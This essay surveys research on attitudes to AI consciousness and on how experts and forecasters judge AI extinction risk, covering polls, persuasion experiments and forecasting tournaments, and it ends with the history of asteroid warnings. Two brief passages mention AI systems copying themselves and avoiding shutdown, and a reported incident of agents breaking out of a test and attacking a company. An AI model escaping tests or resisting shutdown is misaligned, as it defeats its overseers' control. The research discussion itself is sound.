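If people were mainly afraid of sounding foolish, expert agreement should also have raised the average a lot, because a belief that every expert shares is respectable. The average did rise, but it was still lower than the ant's. However, no such agreement exists today, so people had to imagine it, and imagining that a belief is respectable may not make it feel respectable.

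The ant's rating of 45 is nearly halfway up the scale, so the comparison is less dismissive than it sounds. The rating is also ambiguous, because someone who is certain that ants feel a little and someone who thinks there is an even chance that they feel a lot might both answer 45. Caviola included animals because people rarely go to any trouble for a single ant, so a machine with the same rating would probably get little protection.

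The averages also hide a deep disagreement. Many participants gave the more advanced versions of Emma very low ratings, and many others gave very high ones. If half the participants had answered 10 and half 80, the average would be 45, even though nobody thought Emma was like an ant. Caviola expects the split to last. His chapter *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* attributes it partly to the difficulty of measuring consciousness and partly to conflicting economic, political and emotional incentives.

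All these answers are about a hypothetical friend. Caviola warned that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, especially about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that real attachments could change their views quickly.

### An AI makes the case for digital humans

Another group of researchers tested whether arguments could change such views. They described "digital humans", complete computer simulations of people's bodies and brains, to 400 Americans representative of the country in age, gender and politics. They told participants that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological ones. Participants rated digital humans and chimpanzees on their capacity for suffering and on how bad it would be to harm one, with 100 meaning the same as for a human.

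Each participant then discussed either digital humans or chimpanzees with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming such a being is as bad as harming a typical human. After four rounds, participants saw their original answers and could change them. The table gives each group's average ratings of the beings it discussed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
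| Digital humans, capacity for suffering | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Digital humans, badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Chimpanzees, capacity for suffering | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Chimpanzees, badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 |

The first figure is remarkable because people had just read in the description that the correct answer was 100. Many of them evidently refused to accept this even for the sake of argument.

The conversation raised concern about digital humans by 12.5 points and concern about chimpanzees by only 3.7, but concern about chimpanzees had much less room to rise. As a share of the distance that remained to 100, the increase was 22 per cent for digital humans and 23 per cent for chimpanzees. Ratings of capacity for suffering rose by similar proportions. So people who had to listen were about as open to an argument about the strange being as to one about the familiar being. This doesn't show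 that they would have chosen to listen, because they were paid to examine the argument, and the absurdity heuristic leads people to dismiss a claim before they examine it.

The experiment also doesn't show that the change lasted. The researchers planned to question the same people about a month later, but had no results from this when they published. They also suspected that some participants had changed their answers to please the researchers. They tried to allow for this by comparing each group with the one that had discussed the other being, but that doesn't correct for people who guessed the purpose of their own conversation.

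The researchers thought that people cared little about digital humans mainly because they doubted that such beings could suffer, not because they were prejudiced against anything digital. The data partly support this. Each extra point in rated capacity for suffering went with about 0.65 extra points in the rated badness of harm. But before the conversation, people rated the badness of harming a digital human 9 points lower than its capacity for suffering, compared with a gap of 3 points for chimpanzees, so some participants may have cared less about digital suffering even when they believed in it.

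The conversation didn't bring people's views closer together. When they rated how bad it is to harm a digital human, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 36 to 39 points. It would be only about 29 if every answer from 0 to 100 were equally common, so a large share of people must have answered near 0 or 100.

### What the public and specialists expect

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 3,500 American adults, conducted in 2021 and 2023. Nearly one in five thought that some AI was already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. A majority also wanted to ban sentient AI, with 61.5 per cent in favour in the main 2023 survey and 69.5 per cent in a supplementary one that year.

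People may support a ban on sentient AI because they think it would suffer, because they think it would be dangerous, or because the idea of a feeling machine disgusts them, and only the first reason implies concern for the machine.

Bans had less support in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among the public, 31 per cent wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience and 41 per cent did not. Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a ban. Respondents in this survey also judged milder measures, such as immediate regulation, which 66 per cent of the public supported. People who can express their unease by supporting regulation may feel less need to support a ban. The wording may matter too, since "sentient AI" sounds more like science fiction than "subjective experience" does.

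The public and the researchers made similar forecasts. The median member of the public saw a 5 per cent chance that AI already had subjective experience in 2024, a 30 per cent chance that it would by 2034 and a 60 per cent chance that it would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1, 25 and 70 per cent. The public thought it more likely that AI will never have subjective experience, with a median of 25 per cent against the researchers' 10. Opinions within each group again varied widely, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points for the 2100 forecasts.

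Respondents also guessed what others would answer. Both groups accurately estimated their own group's answers about the year by which AI would have subjective experience with a given probability. Where people guessed wrong, they tended to think that others expected conscious AI sooner than those others did. Respondents therefore didn't overestimate each other's doubt, which is evidence against one way ridicule could silence people, in which believers keep quiet because they wrongly think everyone else finds the idea absurd.

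Specialists made similar forecasts. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting about computer systems with subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will create one. The median estimates were 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. These figures are high given the demanding definition. The experts had to count only minds with at least a typical human's capacity for welfare, which excludes a brief feeling during a program's training.

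The median expert also expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, the total welfare capacity of digital minds would at least equal that of all 8 billion humans. The experts disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad on the whole, and leaned very slightly towards good. Many s-risks involve large numbers of minds whose misery goes unnoticed, so these experts evidently treat a subject that many listeners would find bizarre as an ordinary forecasting problem.

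People who think digital minds are impossible seldom make a career of studying them, and few would spend over an hour on a questionnaire about them. Caviola concedes that this may have inflated the estimates. He points out that the AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave similar answers, even though he and his colleagues had found them through their publications at leading conferences. This reduces the concern, but researchers who thought the subject silly could still have ignored the invitation.

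Philosophers are more divided. Caviola's essay *AI rights will divide us* cites a survey in which 39 per cent of them thought future AI systems could be conscious and 27 per cent thought this implausible.

### Why the answers seem to clash

In a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 Americans attributed some consciousness to large language models such as ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reported this in its headline as most people answering yes. Ladak and Caviola's participants, however, thought that even a perfect imitation of a human hardly felt anything. Other American results fall between these two.

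| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Do large language models have any consciousness? | 67% allow at least some | PRISM |
| Is any AI sentient now? | 19% yes | Anthis and colleagues |
| How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |
| Could AI be conscious in principle? | 23% yes | PRISM |
| Will AI sentience ever be possible? | 38% yes, 24% no, the rest unsure | *AI rights will divide us* |
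| How likely is AI with subjective experience by 2100? | Median 60% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |

The answers about present systems are compatible. Caviola suggested that someone even slightly unsure whether ChatGPT is conscious will choose a point a little above the bottom of the scale, and so count as attributing some consciousness to it. If a third of people answered 0 and two-thirds answered 15, the average would be 10, about what ChatGPT received in his own experiment, and 67 per cent would count as attributing some consciousness to it, even if hardly any of them believed it was conscious. So Colombatto overstated the result when she told the university that AI consciousness "is already a reality" for most of the public.

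The answers about the future are harder to reconcile. Only 23 per cent of people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle, yet the median person gives it a 60 per cent chance by 2100. This is probably partly because people with no idea can answer a probability question with something near 50, but when asked what is possible, they have to choose a side or admit they are unsure.

The form of the question also affected the 2024 forecasts. Some respondents had to name the year by which AI would have subjective experience with 90 per cent probability, and the public's median was 2075. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put the chance at only 60 per cent by 2100. The people naming years could not answer "never", which must have made their dates earlier. The researchers found no significant difference overall between the two forms of question, but the gap at high probabilities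 is large enough to matter.

People may also judge a general statement differently from a particular case. In the 2024 survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Yet participants rated Emma, a charming colleague who shares her dreams, barely above ChatGPT. People may assume that a machine would need feelings to do such things but, when a story describes one doing them, conclude that it didn't need feelings after all. If so, they won't automatically come to see AI as conscious as it becomes more capable.

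Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world whether they agreed that AI will always be a "well-oiled machine" without consciousness. Between 93 and 100 per cent agreed in Arabic-speaking regions, but only 19 to 22 per cent in southern Europe. The idea of conscious AI can evidently be almost unthinkable in one place and quite normal in another, though the answers may also reflect differences in religion or translation.

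There is little new polling from 2026. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a review by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes the public as increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to AI. But the opinion studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025, and most of them surveyed people only once, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They also predate much more capable systems.

Comșa notes that what AI systems say about themselves also influences opinion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash replied that it was not conscious when asked in March 2026, and several rival systems gave similar answers. Comșa thinks Gemini's reply very likely came from its developer's training rather than from real self-assessment. People who use such systems every day hear them deny having feelings, so a poll about ChatGPT may partly measure what its developer trained it to say.

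### Mercy without belief

People may treat a machine well without believing that it feels anything. Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis tested this with a representative sample of Americans, who talked to a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and to suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could press a "harm" button, which earned them an extra five cents and made the AI beg them to stop, or another button, which earned nothing extra and made the AI thank them.

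Most participants rated the AI's capacity for suffering at or near zero, before and after. Yet on average they pressed the harm button only about 1.4 times out of three. Many said they didn't think the AI could really suffer but still thought pressing the button was wrong, or didn't want to be the kind of person who would press it.

The researchers told another group that the replies had been prepared before the study, so no live AI was responding. People in this group pressed the button freely. The words were just as unpleasant, so distress at reading them can't explain the difference. Caviola concluded that people hold back when they feel someone is there, even if they don't think it is conscious.

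Participants may instead have acted out of concern for the AI. The researchers had told them that experts could not rule out real suffering. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance of torturing a conscious being would answer "near zero" about suffering, but may still reasonably give up five cents to avoid that risk. She may also reasonably stop worrying once the replies come from a script. The participants' own explanations support Caviola's reading, but as with other polls that ask for reasons, people may not know why they acted as they did.

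People who doubt that an AI is conscious may still support precautions. In the May 2024 survey, the median member of the public needed to be only 67 per cent confident that an AI had subjective experience before granting it some moral consideration. 85 per cent wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place immediately, although it was unclear from the question whether the safeguards would protect humans or machines.

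Five cents is also very little, and people did more harm when the researchers offered more. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws lessons from attitudes to animals and includes economic factors among the influences on what people believe about other minds. Most people accept that pigs are conscious, yet farmers still raise them in miserable conditions because consumers want cheap meat. If treating software kindly became expensive, people could neglect it for the same reason, rather than because the idea of conscious software seems strange.

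### Strangeness, imitation or biology

Serious thinkers also doubt machine consciousness, so members of the public who doubt it aren't necessarily doing so because the idea is strange. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The main rival view, computational functionalism, holds that any system that performs the right computations has a mind, whatever it is made of. A functionalist should rate an exact digital copy of a human brain about as highly for consciousness as a human.

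According to the essay *Don't dethrone consciousness* (2026), the Pope has declared on religious grounds that no AI could ever be conscious, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued on secular grounds that today's systems aren't conscious. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that nobody has enough evidence to decide and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

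The Emma experiment gives some evidence that ordinary people share Seth's view. Participants rated a living ant above a nonliving but exact copy of a human brain, and the highest-rated version of Emma also had a living body. But a robot body, friendship and the approval of experts also raised her rating, and none of these would make her alive. Anyone who is sure that consciousness requires life also should not put the chance of conscious AI by 2100 at 60 per cent, unless they expect engineers to build living machines.

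People could also have a good reason for doubt that involves neither biology nor strangeness. Emma's makers designed her to express feelings as a human does, so she would talk about her dreams whether or not she had any. Because her behaviour is equally likely either way, Bayes' rule implies that it should not change the listener's opinion. Comșa makes a similar point about present systems, whose developers train them to imitate human writing, including people's reports of their own experiences. This explains why Emma's charm had so little effect and why it helped that she had once been human, since nobody had designed her childhood behaviour to imitate feelings. It doesn't explain why the copied brain added so little, because a copy would share the mechanism behind human feelings as well as the behaviour.

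Even a considered view can depend on a sense of the absurd. Comșa recounts a famous objection to functionalism, which is that it implies a nation could feel pain if every citizen played the part of a neuron. Many philosophers reject functionalism because they find this unbelievable, while others dispute the intuition. Someone who has studied the question for years may therefore still reject digital sentience partly because of how it sounds, as Scott Alexander's account of argument would predict.

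To separate biology from strangeness, a researcher could ask people about human brain cells grown in a dish and connected to a computer. Such tissue is alive but very odd, and scientists already debate whether it might become conscious. If people rate the tissue far above a digital copy of the same cells, biology matters to them. If they dismiss both, strangeness is a better explanation, provided that a separate group has found the two equally odd to talk about. A researcher could also ask doubters what would change their minds. Seth, for example, thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. People reacting only to the idea's oddness may not be able to name anything.

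Strange ideas become less strange as people get used to them, so another test may be whether doubts about conscious machines fade over time. If they fade without any new argument or discovery, they were probably never a considered view. Shevlin, in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, observes that users increasingly attribute minds to AI, especially now that companies offer artificial companions. But someone who talks to a companion every evening also grows attached to a product that its makers designed to seem human. A researcher could separate familiarity from attachment by giving one group a companion for a month and another group a month of news items that mention conscious machines as a routine subject, without arguing for them. If the second group's doubts also faded, attachment could not be the reason.

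## How experts, forecasters and grant reviewers treat unfamiliar risks

Specialists ought to be less easily put off by strange ideas than the general public, because they know of odd ideas in their field that turned out to be true and can check an argument instead of judging it by what it resembles. But they also know exactly what their colleagues regard as normal, so they may be quicker than anyone else to notice a departure from it.

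### Novel proposals in grant review

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. The school received 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The reviewers were 142 of its own researchers, who had published an average of about 100 papers each. Every reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

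To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. They estimated that, after adjusting for other differences between proposals, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.9 points. This is a large penalty, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6 points. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised a proposal's score.

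The study randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but could not randomize novelty, so Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for each proposal's topic and length, its author's publications and other features. They had this information only for proposals from within the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They admit that very novel research may produce worse results on average, but they argue that reviewers' scores for it would then have been more spread out, since risky projects should have more variable results. This argument is weak, because a reviewer who knows that several proposals are risky but can't tell which will succeed may reasonably give them all the same low score.

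Boudreau and colleagues also measured how closely each reviewer's own publications matched the proposal. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity made reviewers hostile. The novelty penalty was not detectably different for close and distant reviewers. Expertise in the subject seems to have made reviewers stricter without making them more welcoming to new ideas. However, all the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment can't show how they compare with lay people.

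Other research on reviewers conflicts with parts of this. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study in which closeness helped applicants: committees at the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to fund those who cited committee members' work. But those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, so they may have been favouring people they knew. The experiment with the invented obesity trial did randomly vary how unconventional the treatment was, and reviewers' scores for most specific criteria hardly differed.

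A proposal can also be novel without seeming strange. One to use a common kidney test on patients with a rare thyroid disease might contain many new pairs of keywords, but it wouldn't strike reviewers as odd. The experiment shows that experts can mark down, and perhaps undervalue, ideas that depart from previous work, but it doesn't show whether they do so because the ideas sound odd.

### The existential-risk tournament

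In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the rules encouraged participants to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

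Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about the long-term risk from AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of discussion.

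They suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, since nobody could soon embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in several decades would do the same. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were about AI in the long run. So they don't seem to have seen themselves as a small minority with a ridiculous belief, although others may have seen them that way.

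### Eighty hours of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

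Between the start and end of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' before the debate and still about 170 times as high afterwards. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the debate.

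By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would move from 0.12 to 20 per cent only after seeing evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By comparison, the imaginary scientific panel in the earlier example was 90 times more likely to warn of a real danger than of an unreal one.

The participants worked hard, and each group could summarise the other's arguments, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result well. One reader did notice an important omission. The worried group began its own summary by claiming that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version left this out. The absurdity heuristic can't be the main explanation either, because people who reject a claim without examining it don't spend 80 hours on it.

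The sceptics accepted several ideas that many people would find bizarre. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, slightly above the worried group's 88 per cent. They also saw a 30 per cent chance that within a thousand years AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population, widespread misery or extinction, compared with the worried group's 40 per cent. The groups differed much more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

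They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived.

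Which outcome people assume by default determines who has to make the longer argument. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and five steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 33 per cent chance of all being right. But if humanity needs five things to go right to survive, and each is 80 per cent likely, the same calculation gives it a 33 per cent chance of surviving. One reader suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, not because it especially liked theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with a good record of prediction is a strong sign that this argument isn't good enough.

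That reply is less convincing because the sceptics were not a random selection of good forecasters. The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, and so probably left out those who were easiest to persuade. Small changes of mind are also common when scholars collaborate with their opponents on ordinary subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of scholars reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Strangeness is therefore not needed to explain the stalemate over AI.

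The sceptics said what would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. If the answer was no, the worried group would become less worried, but the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The sceptics generally cared more about demonstrations than theory, so incidents like the one in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, ought to have raised their estimates. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out.

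### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
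| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This supports the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but AI was an exception, and the assumption made their forecasts about it less accurate.

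Forecasters expected too little progress from AI but too much from climate technology, which governments discuss all the time. For 2024, the median superforecaster had predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median specialist 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Strangeness could produce this pattern, but the pattern rests on only a few questions, and the four AI results are not independent because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems.

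The specialists are not necessarily right about extinction. An AI can win a mathematics medal without posing any danger to humanity, and participants' accuracy had no detectable connection with how much long-term risk they saw. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

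### What AI researchers say about extinction

The tournament's specialists were a small group. According to the AI Impacts *FAQ*, the organization's lead researcher, Katja Grace, has led four much larger surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and described headlines that reported this as a 5 per cent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". The headlines left out the loss of human power and made a median sound like an agreed estimate.

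AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the survey's results for 1,580 respondents. The median probability for the same outcome had risen to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

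The apparent doubling of the median overstates the difference in answers. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a modest share change their answers. In the combined results, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers answered 10 per cent or more. If about twenty of them had answered slightly lower, the median would have dropped below 10 per cent.

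Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is put. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own field, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent for extinction doesn't deserve much weight.

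Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invited researchers replied. As with the separate survey on conscious machines, those who found the subject silly may have ignored the invitation. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, checked for this type of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried researchers within each group could still have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks the latest survey includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. It is unclear which way this would bias the results.

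The earlier survey's answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, so this result does not directly update the earlier figures. But together the surveys make it hard to argue that AI researchers as a profession consider the danger too absurd to discuss.

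### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Some researchers may doubt the danger from AI because they have never properly heard the case for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) One term was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

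Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts were less worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, a weak relationship that accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The contrast was clearer on whether humans could always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Of those who knew the term *scalable oversight*, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought so, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

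Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, and blames public discussion for giving them cartoonish versions of AI risk, like *The Terminator*. But worry could just as easily come before knowledge. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while one who thinks the idea is silly doesn't. Or something else could explain both the worry and the knowledge, such as a taste for abstract argument or a friend who works on AI safety.

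How Field recruited participants adds to the problem. About 9 per cent of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose that they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence on a five-point scale, that the standard deviation of all familiarity scores was 1.3, and that familiarity made no difference to opinions within either group. The difference between the groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.19 by itself, which is most of the correlation Field found.

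Field also tested cause and effect by randomly assigning participants to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on opinion compared with the article. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

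The debate study is a tougher test, because its sceptics became thoroughly familiar with the arguments and changed their estimates by 0.02 percentage points. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, since they were chosen for their scepticism. Familiarity might still change the minds of researchers who have no firm opinion. A study could test this by offering a course on AI safety to a large group of such researchers, randomly choosing half to take it first, and comparing the two halves' views a few months later.

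### What lies behind expert doubt

Some experts seem to react to how a warning sounds. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal Nature that dismissed concerns about AI, including Russell's, as "fearmongering narratives". It argues that Nature can't have had the expertise to be so certain, and that such dismissiveness would be surprising in an ordinary scientific dispute. On Hollander's account, Russell's eminence should have given him plenty of latitude to voice unusual views. But the editorial also suggested that talk of all-powerful machines benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and this objection to the companies' interests could be sincere.

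The grant experiment and forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI but overestimate climate technology are both consistent with this reading. The strongest evidence against it comes from experts who looked closely. The sceptics in the debate study took strange possibilities seriously and still thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and a majority agreed that some AI systems might one day have a welfare that matters. If strangeness has a large effect on experts, it is probably on those who never open the survey or read the arguments, and researchers know least about them.

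Different background views best explain why experts who do examine the case still disagree. The two sides in the debate study had nearly the same expectations about AI's eventual abilities and similar long-term fears, but their estimates of when AI would take over from humans were four centuries apart. Believing that the world changes slowly is not a reaction to strangeness, as long as people apply that belief to familiar subjects too, but the climate forecasts give reason to doubt that forecasters always do.

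Other experts give specific reasons for caution. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. His objection applies equally to warnings about human terrorists, so it can't be a reaction to the idea of hostile machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can disprove the predictions, which makes them resemble religious arguments. This criticism is fair to people who name no observation that would change their minds, but the worried participants in the debate study did name some.

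These reasons justify doubt, but perhaps not the extreme confidence of an estimate like 0.12 per cent when other informed people say 20. A listener who cannot tell which group is right could take the simple average of their estimates, which is about 10 per cent. She could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low estimates and yields about 1.7 per cent. Even the lower figure is much too high to justify ignoring the danger on the grounds that experts disagree.

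## Two older warnings: asteroid impacts and self-replicating nanomachines

Experts are still arguing about AI, but they have had decades to assess two strange warnings from the 1980s. Astronomers warned that an asteroid could wreck civilisation, and the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic self-replicating machines could consume the living world. Governments now search for dangerous asteroids and have practised deflecting one. Hardly any scientists worry about Drexler's scenario, and he has called it obsolete himself.

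### How asteroids became a subject

By the 1980s, scientists had been warning about asteroid impacts for decades. Fletcher Watson, a Harvard astronomer, wrote in 1941 about the danger of a collision with an asteroid a few miles wide, and other eminent scientists made similar forecasts in 1949 and 1957. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what to do if an asteroid called Icarus were heading for the Earth. Nothing came of the forecasts or the class's plan. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, describes what changed later. Chapman took part in many of the events, so he is well informed but not neutral. In his favour, he had no funding to study the hazard and thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

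The evidence improved greatly around 1980. Rocks from the Apollo missions let scientists date the Moon's craters and so work out how often large objects hit the Moon and the Earth. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues used a layer of the metal iridium in Italian rock to argue that an asteroid about 6 miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. The following summer NASA brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts to Snowmass, Colorado. They estimated the risk to civilisation, compared it with other natural hazards, and discussed using nuclear explosives to destroy an approaching asteroid.

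The group wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA intended to release but never did. Some people suspected that NASA had held it back because of the nuclear proposals. Chapman later interviewed the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, along with other members and the NASA official responsible. He concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. A historian who knew only that a report on asteroid impacts was never released might easily have blamed ridicule of the subject.

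Strangeness is a better explanation for what happened in 1988. Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison submitted an abstract on the present danger of impacts to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they were concerned that the topic would distort the rational discussion they hoped to have about the dinosaurs and other upheavals in the history of life. The two men appealed and got space for a poster, but no talk. The organisers were happy to discuss an impact 65 million years ago, though the same physics implies that another could happen. They may just have wanted to keep to their subject. But many palaeontologists still resisted the impact theory, so its supporters had little credibility to risk on a second odd claim.

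### The giggle factor

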